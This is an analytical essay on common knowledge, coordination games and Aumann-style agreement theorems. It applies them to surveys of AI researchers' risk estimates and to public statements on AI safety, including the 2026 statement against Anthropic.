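There is some experimental evidence that publicity matters. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, describes a study by Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico, where people listened to an audio soap opera that opposed violence against women. The soap opera had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it at home on a CD player, but it did when organisers played it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. Reading a paper about AI alone is more like listening to the CD. However, the study covered only one village, and people who listen together can also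 talk afterwards, so conversation may have changed their minds more than the knowledge that others were listening.

Philosophers disagree about whether people ever have common knowledge in the strict sense, which requires an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs. A popular objection is that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many beliefs. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, thinks this objection is weak, because he believes, for every whole number above zero, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly that many times. A more practical difficulty is that people quickly lose track of who believes what about whom. In experiments that Lederman cites, they did about as well as chance at remembering statements with six layers of belief. He therefore distinguishes the formal definition from the ordinary sense that something is out in the open, as when two diners catch each other's eye because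 a couple at the next table has started shouting. Researchers can judge whether a survey's results are out in the open among their colleagues, though they are unlikely to count layers of belief.

### Why nearly common knowledge can fail

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a great many layers of knowledge about what others know can completely fail to support coordination that would be possible with infinitely many.

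In a version of his game, Ruth and Igor are each deciding whether to sign a protest letter, which will succeed only if both sign and most of their colleagues are worried. There is a 20 percent chance that most are not worried, and only Ruth learns directly whether they are. If most are worried, her computer automatically emails Igor's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, so eventually one does and the exchange stops. Ruth and Igor can each see how many emails their own computer has sent. A successful letter is worth 1 to each of them, and signing in vain is worth −3 to whoever signs.

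If Igor gets no email, either most colleagues are not worried or Ruth's email got lost. The probability that they are not worried is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 96 percent

so he does not sign. Now suppose that Ruth knows most colleagues are worried, but has received no confirmation. Either her email got lost, which had a 1 percent chance, or it arrived and Igor's reply got lost, which had a 0.99 percent chance. Her email is therefore slightly more likely to have been the one that got lost, and in that case Igor will not sign. Even if he would sign in the other case, her expected payoff from signing is about 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 3, or roughly −1. So she does not sign either.

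Now suppose that Igor did get Ruth's email and his computer replied, but he has heard nothing since. By the same calculation, his reply probably never reached her. He has worked out that she won't sign without it, so he won't sign either. The same argument applies however many emails arrive. After twenty have arrived, both know that most colleagues are worried, and each knows a great deal about what the other knows, but neither signs.

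More reliable email would not help. If each email gets lost with probability ε, and someone gets no reply to an email, the chance that their email was lost, rather than the reply, is 1 / (2 − ε), which is always more than half. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, set out this calculation for two generals who communicate by messenger and want to attack only together. They add that a single message would nearly always be enough if the generals could be relied on to follow orders. The problem arises because each general decides for himself after seeing which messages arrived.

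Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a weaker standard. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has at least probability p, everyone thinks there is at least probability p that everyone thinks so, and so on. Morris and Shin report that people who could coordinate with common knowledge can nearly always do so with common p-belief if p is close enough to 1, and that this kind of coordination requires common p-belief. Ruth and Igor would need a p above 75 percent, because signing in vain is three times as bad for them as success is good. Their emails cannot raise p above 50 percent, because each of them always doubts whether the last email arrived.

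A different arrangement easily meets this standard. Suppose the pollster emails Ruth and Igor separately, and both know that the pollster always emails everyone when most people are worried. Whoever gets the email is 99 percent sure that the other has it too. When both have it, each is 99 percent sure that both have it, 99 percent sure that the other is 99 percent sure of this, and so on. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* similarly finds that if a mediator informs both players alike and messages rarely fail, the players can coordinate with mutual knowledge alone.

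A published survey is closer to this arrangement than to the endless confirmations, because readers get the result from a common source. Whether the result becomes common knowledge depends on how sure each reader can be that the others have read it. A result that spreads from one laboratory to the next by word of mouth is less likely to become common knowledge. According to *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on Rubinstein's game, coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once.

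### A field of a hundred researchers

Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers in a field are worried about AI, and each will say so in public only if at least 40 others will. A survey then reports that 60 percent of the field is worried, but not everyone reads it, and those who don't read it stay silent.

Ruth is worried and reads the survey. If half the field has read it, she can expect about 30 of the other 59 worried researchers to know the result. She needs at least 40 others to speak, so she stays silent. If 80 percent have read it, she can expect about 47 of them to know the result. If they all speak, she wants to speak too, and the same is true of each of them, so speaking out is stable. The threshold is a readership of 40/59, or about 68 percent. Random variation in who has read the survey is unlikely to change either outcome. If each of the 59 has an 80 percent chance of having read it,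 the chance that at least 40 have is about 99 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is less than 1 percent.

Ruth also has to know how widely her 47 potential allies think the survey has been read, because they are making the same calculation and will speak only if they think the readership is high. If 80 percent of the field has read the survey but every reader guesses that only half has, all of them stay silent, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that the guess was right.

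Silence remains stable even if everyone knows that 80 percent have read the survey. As long as Ruth expects nobody else to speak, she expects to be alone if she speaks, and everyone else is in the same position. Chwe gives the example of a march that millions of people would each join only if a million others did. Everyone might march or everyone might stay home, and either outcome is stable. Publishing a survey can make it possible for researchers to speak out, but they still need something, such as a date or a letter to sign, that leads them to expect one another to do so at the same time.

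The example also assumes that worried researchers want to take part once enough others do. Chwe distinguishes such coordination problems from free-rider problems, in which people would rather leave the effort to others no matter how many join in. If Ruth would rather finish her paper and leave the protest to 47 colleagues, knowing that they have read the survey will not get her to join them.

Companies could be in either position. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees, says that competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Common knowledge that they all wanted to slow down might be enough if each company would do so once the others did. But if each would rather race ahead while the others slowed down, they would need some way to check on and penalise one another. The statement asks for technical and governance tools, which suggests that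 the signatories do not expect shared concern to be enough.

### How many researchers know the results

According to AI Impacts, the paper on the 2016 round of the ESPAI was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. But discussion by journalists and the public does not show how many machine-learning researchers know what the survey found, let alone how many think their colleagues know.

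Grace's defence of the survey hints that its results may not be common knowledge. She argues that AI-safety enthusiasts did not skew the sample, because few invited researchers recognise her team. In 2024 only four respondents mentioned her name in their written answers, and two of those said they were familiar with her. This is weak evidence, since most people who knew of her had no reason to write it down, and some may know the results but not who produced them. Still, it is hard to argue both that few researchers recognise the survey and that its results are common knowledge among them. If the survey is little known in the field, its sample is more likely to be representative, but it can do less to coordinate researchers.

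The team contacts much of the field directly, and its invitations link to earlier results. But it writes to each person individually, so the invitations are more like Dole's phone calls than his commercials. A recipient who knows how the team chooses its sample can infer that many of her colleagues were also invited, but she can't infer that they followed the links.

Repetition should help create common knowledge, since Chwe notes that people who hear a message repeatedly become more confident that others have heard it too. A researcher who has seen the 5 percent figure in two newspapers, a talk and an online argument can reasonably assume that most of her colleagues have seen it somewhere.

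Common knowledge may also exist in parts of the field but not in the whole. News spreads fastest through loose acquaintances, who connect groups that would otherwise have little contact. Yet Chwe observes that studies often find close-knit groups better at acting together. He explains that their members' friends know one another, so each member has a good idea of what the others know. Everyone in one laboratory might therefore know that everyone there has read the survey, without knowing whether anyone in the laboratory across town has. That is enough for Ruth's lunch with Igor, but a protest by the whole field would need common knowledge across laboratories.

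AI Impacts could measure this by asking its next respondents whether they knew the previous survey's median and what share of their colleagues they think knew it. In the example of the hundred researchers, that estimate determines whether anyone speaks.

### Same number, different meanings

People who have all seen the figure may still have learned different things from it. The news site Decrypt reported the median probability of 5 percent as the share of experts who were worried, so its readers would conclude that the other 95 percent were not. But 58 percent of the respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

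Ruth might not notice such a misunderstanding. Suppose she mentions "the 5 percent in that survey" and Igor, who read Decrypt, nods. She assumes he knows that over half of their colleagues share her concern. He thinks she means a fringe of one in twenty. Both remember the right number, and each knows that the other does, but they have opposite impressions of their colleagues' views.

If everyone in the field had read only Decrypt's version, a false belief could have become common knowledge in Lewis's sense. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because nothing guarantees that what people share is knowledge, or even true.

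Readers must also trust the survey and expect others to trust it. Ruth may find Grace's answers to the critics convincing, but if she thinks Igor has seen only the Scientific American headline about exaggerated risks, she cannot count on him as an informed ally. Someone who distrusts the survey will probably expect sensible colleagues to distrust it too. Grace wrote the FAQ because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the survey's credibility, but it can help create common knowledge only to the extent that people know others have read it.

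In the example of the hundred researchers, misunderstanding and distrust have the same effect as a smaller readership:

| Share of the field that has read the survey | Share of readers who understand and trust it | Informed allies a worried reader can expect | Can speaking out be stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 30 | No |
| 80% | 100% | 47 | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 38 | No |
| 95% | 80% | 45 | Yes |

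If the survey has a readership of 80 percent and one reader in five misunderstands or distrusts it, the worried researchers can no longer count on 40 others.

### Signed statements

According to its introduction, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* was partly intended to "create common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures were worried about the most severe risks of AI. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

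For this purpose, a signed statement has several advantages over a survey. A sentence that fits in a headline is hard to misreport. Readers do not have to trust a sampling method, only that the signatures are genuine, and the organisers verified them by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Most importantly, the signatories did in public what Ruth is afraid to do. Someone who answers 5 percent in an anonymous survey may later deny it, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could hardly deny having signed.

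The press release named these people on the day the statement came out, so none of them had to go first. Publishing names together is one way to end a stable silence. Chwe describes a stricter version, Callisto, an online system for reporting sexual assault that was then still in development. A survivor could upload evidence, which the system would forward to the authorities only if another person reported the same perpetrator, so nobody would have to be the sole accuser. In the field of a hundred researchers, an organiser could collect signatures in confidence and promise to publish them only once there were 41. Ruth could then sign without guessing what anyone else would do.

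But a list of names does not show what share of the field agrees. The press release noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the absence of Meta's Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Readers could guess why someone as famous as LeCun had not signed, but they could not tell whether the thousands of less famous researchers who were missing disagreed, disliked the wording or had never heard of the statement. The ESPAI, by contrast, gives a rough idea of how common a concern is, but does not show who would defend it in public.

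*Pacing the Frontier* falls in between. In late July 2026, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, had signed anonymously. Those signatures add to the count, but Ruth cannot tell whether Igor's is among them. So even among people willing to support a public request to their own government, a sizeable minority did not want colleagues or employers to see their names.

A short sentence is also easier to sign because it leaves more out. DW observed that the 2023 statement did not say what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it. So the signatories could know that they all took the risk of extinction seriously without knowing what the others were prepared to do about it. Chwe contrasts attempts to persuade families one at a time with the pledges that ended footbinding in China. Families promised publicly that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry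 women with bound feet. Each family then knew what the others would do, and that an unbound daughter could still find a husband. According to research by Gerry Mackie that Chwe cites, the custom was more than a thousand years old and collapsed within a generation.

In November 2026, it became clear how little the signatories of the 2023 statement had agreed on. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who lead Anthropic, had signed it. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of weakening its safety pledges while using safety to attract investors and staff. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder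 of xAI, signed both statements.

The new coalition was unusually broad. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it included Nobel and Turing laureates as well as Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. Soares and Verdon probably agree about little else, but both could sign because the statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic. Someone who believes the warning can object that Anthropic is reckless, while someone who thinks it is nonsense can object that Anthropic is hypocritical and wants power. The statement therefore made public that many prominent people distrust Anthropic, but readers cannot tell from the list of signatories how many fear extinction.

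Thomas Dietterich, one of the signatories, had declined to answer the ESPAI in 2023. He was one of more than 15,000 people who did not respond to the survey, and nobody could have inferred his opinion from that. His signature on the statement makes his opinion of Anthropic clear, but it would be a mistake to assume he has adopted the view of extinction reported in the survey.

Readers also consider who is behind a statement when they judge what a signature on it means. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said that it had "joined" the coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only the announcement could easily think the alliance was more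 spontaneous than the newsletter suggests.

The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. The statement may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised without it. But common knowledge could not easily influence the sale. An investor who expects the shares to rise can profit from buying them whether or not others stay away, so she has little reason to care that a thousand scientists know of one another's disapproval. The statement also urges readers to "reject" Anthropic's conduct without saying how. They could have boycotted its products, refused to work there or lobbied for new laws. Morris and Shin found that coordination becomes much harder when people have many options. In one of their models, people choose from a continuous range of actions and want to match one another. Even if they are almost certain which action is best for everyone,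 and almost certain that the others are too, they settle on the same action regardless of this information.

### What becomes common knowledge

A well-known survey can make several things common knowledge, and the easiest is that the survey exists. After thousands of invitations, four rounds and years of headlines, a researcher can reasonably assume that her colleagues have heard of "that survey where they ask about extinction". This makes it easier for her to bring it up at lunch, but it doesn't tell her what they think the result was. Grace raises a similar problem with fire alarms, since people who all know that the others can hear the alarm must still judge how serious it is.

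Collective action requires common knowledge that many experts are concerned. Michael and colleagues hoped the NLP metasurvey would provide something like this, and wrote that with it "we can know that we know". This is difficult to achieve because researchers have to interpret the result in the same way and trust it, and "many" and "concerned" are both vague. Igor can answer Ruth's figure from the ESPAI with the 3 percent from the University College London survey, and someone who has heard of both may not know which one his colleagues have in mind. A more modest claim, that a substantial minority of researchers see a real chance of extinction, is more likely to become common knowledge. Most of the criticism of the ESPAI doesn't undermine it, and people can accept it without agreeing on a number. It may be enough to make the subject respectable, but not to assure 60 worried researchers that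 40 others will join them.

Disagreement among experts is easier to establish. Nobody has to trust the ESPAI's sample to see it, because the survey's critics publicly disagree with many of its respondents. Someone who rejects the survey because they think fear of extinction is foolish adds to the evidence of disagreement. This may be all Ruth needs for a conversation over lunch, since people can discuss an open question without looking foolish. But knowing that experts disagree gives no one a reason to expect others to act, and anyone who would rather wait can cite the disagreement as a reason. Aumann's theorem also implies that disagreement could never be common knowledge among ideally rational people with the same starting probabilities.

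## Whether knowing the average should make experts agree

A researcher who answered the ESPAI's extinction questions in 2023 can now compare her estimates with her colleagues' and may well keep her own. That seems reasonable. It appears to conflict with Aumann's theorem, but the theorem depends on assumptions that no real survey meets. Examining these assumptions helps a reader like Ruth decide how much to change her own estimate in response to the published figures.

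### Why the estimates should match

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior (the probabilities they start with before getting any evidence), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have quite different evidence and don't tell each other what it is.

His simplest illustration is a coin that may be biased. Ruth and Igor both start out thinking that every degree of bias is equally likely. Ruth then privately sees one toss come up heads, and Igor sees another come up tails. On these assumptions, someone who has seen h heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

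(h + 1) / (n + 2)

so Ruth says 2/3 and Igor says 1/3. If each knows that the other saw a single toss, each can work out from the other's number how it landed. Now they have the same evidence, one head and one tail, and both say 1/2. Neither has given in to the other. Each has used the other's opinion as evidence about the coin.

Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely situations, which can be pictured as envelopes numbered 1 to 4. Envelopes 1 and 4 contain a prize, and someone picks an envelope at random. Ruth learns whether its number is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). Igor learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other gets.

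Suppose the envelope is number 1. Ruth knows that it is 1 or 2, so she gives the prize a probability of 1/2. Igor knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3. Ruth can work out Igor's probability, and he can work out hers, because she would say 1/2 after either hint. So they know each other's probabilities and still disagree, though neither has made a mistake. But the probabilities are not common knowledge, because Igor cannot rule out envelope 3, and if it were 3, Ruth would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

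The proof is short, and Aumann called it "mathematically trivial". Let S be the set of situations that his search for common knowledge reaches from the actual one. Ruth's possible hints divide S into groups G₁, G₂ and so on. If it is common knowledge that she gives event A the probability q, she must give it q in every group. In terms of the prior P, this means that

P(A and Gᵢ) = q × P(Gᵢ)

for each group. Adding up all the groups gives P(A and S) = q × P(S), so q is simply the probability of A given S. Igor's hints divide the same set S into different groups, but the same addition shows that his probability is also the probability of A given S. The two numbers are therefore equal. The proof does not cover the envelopes because the search reaches all four of them, and Igor's probability is 1/3 for three of them and 1 for the fourth.

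### Talking until they agree

If Ruth and Igor keep announcing their probabilities, they will end up agreeing. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved this in *We Can't Disagree Forever* for any two people with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of information.

In the envelope example, this happens quickly. Ruth says 1/2, from which Igor learns nothing. Igor says 1/3, so Ruth can rule out envelope 4. Ruth then says 1/2 again. If it were envelope 3, she would now know that and say 0, so Igor learns that it is envelope 1 or 2 and changes his estimate to 1/2.

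Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities can take many rounds. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 rounds and then agree in round n. The two people may still be learning from each other while their stated probabilities stay the same.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that experts have used everything they know between them. Pivato (2008), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation*, gives two examples. Ruth sees one fair coin land heads, and Igor sees another land heads. Each says there is a 50 percent chance that both coins landed heads. Someone who had seen tails would have said 0, so when they hear each other's answers, both move to 100 percent. Their first answer was far too low, even though they agreed on it. If the question is instead whether the two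 coins match, each says 50 percent and would have said the same after seeing tails. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, so both stay at 50 percent, although together they have enough information to be certain.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such failures are rare in theory. With probability 1, two people reach in one step the figure they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. Different evidence nearly always leads to at least slightly different probabilities, so each can infer the other's evidence from an exact probability. Survey respondents, however, prefer round numbers. Two researchers who both answer 5 percent may have different reasons, and a reader cannot recover those reasons from the number. If the reasons are independent, the right estimate given all of them could be well above or below 5 percent.

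### When only a summary is public

A single summary figure, like those in the ESPAI's headlines, can be enough for agreement, even though it does not give each person's answer. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page set out the main result in a 1983 working paper, *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics*, and published it in 1986. In their model, n people start with the same prior and each gets some private information. If a suitable statistic of their probabilities for an event becomes common knowledge, all n probabilities must be equal. People can reach this point in stages. Someone publishes the statistic, everyone revises their probability, and the process repeats. If there are finitely many possible pieces of information, this ends in agreement after finitely many rounds.

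*Common Knowledge of an Aggregate of Expectations* (Brandenburger, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 1990) simplified the proof and extended it from probabilities to people's expected values for any quantity, such as a country's growth rate next year. *Common Knowledge of a Multivariate Aggregate Statistic* (Nielsen, 1995) extended it to several quantities at once. *Common Knowledge of Summary Statistics* (Brandenburger and Geanakoplos, 1988) covers the case most like the ESPAI, surveys of business confidence in which companies predict growth or inflation and then learn the average prediction. If the companies can revise their predictions afterwards, under certain conditions they converge on a single prediction.

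McKelvey and Page called the basic kind of suitable statistic "stochastically monotone". Its expected value must rise whenever the distribution of at least one person's possible answers shifts upwards and nobody's shifts downwards, however the answers depend on one another. This is hard to check directly. Brandenburger and Bergin (1990), in *A Simple Characterization of Stochastically Monotone Functions*, found that it is equivalent to something much simpler. The statistic must be a sum with one term for each person,

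f(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ)

in which every term strictly increases with that person's answer. Wakker (1992), in *Characterizing stochastically monotone functions by multiattribute utility theory*, later showed that the same condition was already familiar from the theory of decisions with several goals.

The mean qualifies because it is a sum in which each term is one person's answer divided by n. A weighted mean also qualifies if every weight is positive. McKelvey and Page also allow any statistic from which readers can calculate such a sum. The geometric mean therefore qualifies as long as nobody answers zero, because its logarithm is the mean of the logarithms of the answers.

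The median does not qualify, because if the person with the highest answer raises it, any sum of this kind goes up but the median stays the same. Even a statistic that rises whenever any answer rises may not be enough. *Common Knowledge With Monotone Statistics* (Bergin, 1998) describes a counterexample that McKelvey and Page found. It also proves that such a statistic works in some special cases, for instance when people get their information independently at random, but the median does not always rise when an answer does, so it fails even this weaker requirement.

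A small example shows how much this matters. An AI system has just taken a test that it was equally likely to pass or fail. Dana has seen the result. Ruth and Igor have not, but they know that one of the three has. A pollster asks each of them for the probability that the system passed:

| Result | Ruth | Igor | Dana | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
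| Fail | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% | 50% |

If the pollster publishes the mean, Ruth and Igor can tell what the result was, and all three agree. If the pollster publishes the median, Ruth and Igor learn nothing, because the median is 50 percent whatever the result. Reading the median aloud in the office would make it common knowledge, and repeating the poll every week would produce the same median. Ruth and Igor would still be at 50 percent and Dana at 100 or 0, even though all three have the same prior and reason perfectly.

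The theorem therefore covers the average probabilities behind the ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI, but not its median of 5 percent for extinction.

In a large survey, though, even the mean reveals little about any one person's knowledge. If one of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question had said 100 percent instead of 50, the mean would have risen by less than 0.04 percentage points, and rounding would usually have hidden the change. A rounded mean doesn't strictly meet the theorem's condition, because small changes in the answers can leave it the same.

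The ESPAI team also reports the distribution of answers, which reveals much more than the median does. In the office example, a list of the three anonymous answers would reveal the test result, as the mean would. A distribution can also show whether everyone in a field gives disaster a 16 percent chance, or most people put the chance near zero and a few think disaster is likely. But readers still have to interpret the extreme answers. In the office example, only someone who has seen the test result would answer 100 percent, whereas a researcher who gives extinction a 90 percent chance may have an excellent argument or may have misread the question.

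### How a real survey differs

The most obvious difference is that the ESPAI's respondents answer only once, and the results come out months later. The next survey goes to a new sample, after more progress in AI, so a change in the median does not show what people learned from the previous survey. In the Delphi technique, which Aumann mentions as a practical way to reconcile probabilities, experts see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The ESPAI team could do this by sending the results to its respondents and asking for new estimates. If the new estimates were closer together, the team would still have to find out whether people had learned something or just disliked being far from the average.

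Respondents may also have different events in mind. Suppose Ruth counts a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an "extremely bad" outcome and gives such outcomes a 10 percent chance, while Igor counts only extinction and says 2 percent. They may agree on how likely each outcome is, in which case learning the other's number gives neither of them a reason to change their own.

The theorem also assumes that each person has a single probability for an event. If an answer depends on how the question is worded, as the ESPAI's dates for HLMI do, a reader cannot tell how much of it reflects what the respondent knows.

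Even a precise and sincere answer is hard to learn from if the reader doesn't know how much evidence is behind it. Aumann illustrates this with the coin again. Ruth sees three heads in four tosses, and Igor sees one head in four tosses. They again say 2/3 and 1/3, as they did after one toss each. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, Ruth may suspect that Igor saw only one and give more weight to her own four. They can still reach agreement, but only through further announcements and difficult calculations. Pivato points out that people in cases like this don't need to share all their data. If Ruth and Igor each added "from four tosses", they could combine their evidence at once.

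AI researchers have no simple measure of how much evidence they hold, like a number of tosses. The ESPAI asks respondents how much they have thought about the subject, but their answers don't show what they know or how much their evidence overlaps. If a hundred respondents all read the same persuasive essay, their answers should count for much less than a hundred independent judgments.

A lack of perfect common knowledge is probably a smaller problem. Pivato writes that Monderer and Samet proved that if people's probabilities are common p-belief with p equal to 1 − ε, any two of those probabilities differ by at most 2ε. For p = 95 percent, that is 10 percentage points. So slight doubt about who knows what could leave two researchers at 1 and 10 percent, but not at 1 and 50 percent.

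### Different starting points

Aumann's most controversial assumption is the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann saw that his theorem could count against this view, since people who respect one another's opinions often "disagree heartily" about probabilities. But he did not think this was conclusive, because people may also suspect one another of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already believe.

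*Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues that a researcher can't fully justify ignoring the survey by saying "We just have different priors", because people can also ask where their priors came from. In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America. Suppose Ruth thinks that studying on another continent would have given her a different prior without changing the true chance of HLMI. Then she has no reason to trust her prior more than the one she would have had. On Hanson's account, she can consistently keep her prior only if she believes that nothing but a difference in the relevant chances would have changed it, and that other people's priors vary for reasons unrelated to the facts. People who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

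This standard is demanding, because few people could say exactly where their intuitions about AI came from. It is most useful when Ruth asks herself where her own views came from. If she picked up her optimism from her supervisor, a survey of people who had other supervisors should change her view more than if she had based it on evidence they have not seen.

Real people also lack the time and brainpower to do all the calculations. *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson 2003) considers two people with a common prior who would like to reason perfectly but cannot. When they agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a question only if they also agree to disagree about an average estimation error, which does not depend on the facts of the case. Ruth and Igor's argument about AI would then be partly about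 how well each of them thinks, so more evidence about AI might not resolve it.

### How people pool information in the laboratory

Experimenters can remove many of these obstacles by giving everyone the same starting probabilities and a clear question. In the experiment reported in *Public and Private Information* (McKelvey and Page, 1990), participants acted on private information and then learned a statistic that combined everyone's actions. They could then revise and act again, for several rounds. Perfect reasoners would have ended up using all the information in the group. The participants revised their actions roughly as the theory predicted, but they learned less from each round than they could have and pooled only part of what they knew.

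*Accounting for noise in the microfoundations of information aggregation*, by Linardi, describes a later experiment with similar results. Participants' reports moved part of the way towards one another and towards the answer that their combined information supported. In two of the arrangements tested, where small errors did the most damage, the published statistics were less accurate than the probability everyone had started with, so participants would have done better to ignore the statistics and keep that prior.

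People may learn too little from a summary partly because they distrust the people whose views it summarises. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave participants enough information to agree, but the participants still disagreed, even when their disagreement was common knowledge. They used information well when they got it directly, but discounted the same kind of information when they had to infer it from what others did. Andreoni and Mylovanov suspect that participants were too sceptical of other people's ability to make decisions.

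A survey median is information of the second kind, since it shows readers respondents' conclusions without the information behind them. If AI researchers behave like these participants, they will learn less from "half of your colleagues say at least 5 percent" than from the arguments that convinced those colleagues. Some caution about the median is justified, because survey respondents may have guessed, whereas the laboratory participants had seen actual evidence. Still, the experiments suggest the ESPAI would influence its readers more if it published respondents' reasons next to their numbers.

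### What lasting disagreement reveals

If experts still disagree after their estimates have become common knowledge, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. Those assumptions include perfect rationality, a common prior and a shared understanding of the question. If only the median is public, as in the office example, disagreement can last even when all of these assumptions hold. Continued disagreement among AI researchers about extinction after four surveys therefore does not show that they are irrational.

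A transcript of the experts' arguments would not prove them irrational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) showed that two perfectly rational people with a common prior could produce any finite exchange of probabilities, unless one claims certainty and the other then disagrees. They might both say 1/4 several times and then both say 3/4. The proof invents whatever private information would make the exchange rational, so it shows that such a conversation is possible, but not that this is a likely explanation of a real one.

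The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson are less forgiving in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, which Econlib (2015) quotes. They stress that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so learning it should remove any disagreement that comes from having different information. They suspect most disagreements last because people think they reason better than others, while criticising others for thinking the same. This is a fair challenge to a researcher who dismisses the ESPAI but can't name anything she knows that its respondents don't. It has less force against someone who thinks most of the respondents answered a hard question in a few seconds.

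### Should one defer to one's peers?

Philosophers discuss a similar problem with fewer formal assumptions. They ask what two people should do when they disagree but consider each other epistemic peers, meaning equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. Conciliationists, including David Christensen and Adam Elga, think that each should move towards the other's opinion. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should become much less confident in her answer, because it would be odd to insist on it just because it is hers.

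Thomas Kelly has defended the opposing view, that a person can sometimes stand firm. If Ruth has judged the evidence correctly and Igor has not, the evidence still supports her conclusion, and she should not give his mistake as much weight as her own reasoning. But people who have judged the evidence badly usually feel just as confident as those who have judged it well, so Ruth may not be able to tell which she has done. Conciliationists also face a problem, because many capable philosophers reject conciliationism, and conciliationists therefore seem obliged to become less confident in it.

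The two friends know from earlier dinners that they are equally good at arithmetic. AI researchers have no such record for predictions about extinction, so they can easily disagree about who counts as a peer. Elga noticed this in disputes about abortion. Opponents also disagree about many connected questions, so each has grounds to think the other less reliable on the whole subject. Similarly, if Ruth and Igor disagree about how hard advanced AI will be to control, how fast it will improve and how carefully companies will behave, they may not regard each other as peers on the risk of extinction.

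If Ruth nevertheless accepted all 1,321 respondents as her peers and gave everyone's opinion equal weight, her own would count for less than a thousandth of the total. She would in effect adopt the respondents' mean of 16 percent.

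## What happened to beliefs after results were published

If many researchers deferred to their colleagues like this, answers would be closer together in each new round of the ESPAI than in the last. So far they have not clearly converged. Some of the averages have moved since 2016, but deference to earlier results explains most of that movement poorly.

### Three rounds of answers

Grace and colleagues report these combined answers for the first three rounds:

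| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. The median in the last row looks very stable despite these drops, which can happen when most people answer in round numbers. With samples of 559 and 2,704 people, the ten-point drop in the share is more than four times the standard error, so it was probably not chance.

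Respondents in 2022 were more likely to quit before the end, and about a quarter of them never answered this question. If those people were the least worried, the 2022 figures were too high. But this can hardly explain the whole drop from 48 percent to 38, because no more than about 7 percent of the missing people could then have answered 10 percent or more. So the respondents of October 2023 were probably a little less afraid of the worst outcomes than those of summer 2022, despite a year of headlines about extinction. They also gave slightly less probability to extremely good outcomes, so they had not simply become more optimistic.

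The forecast for HLMI hardly changed in the six years after 2016, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average over the same period, and 11 of them moved later.

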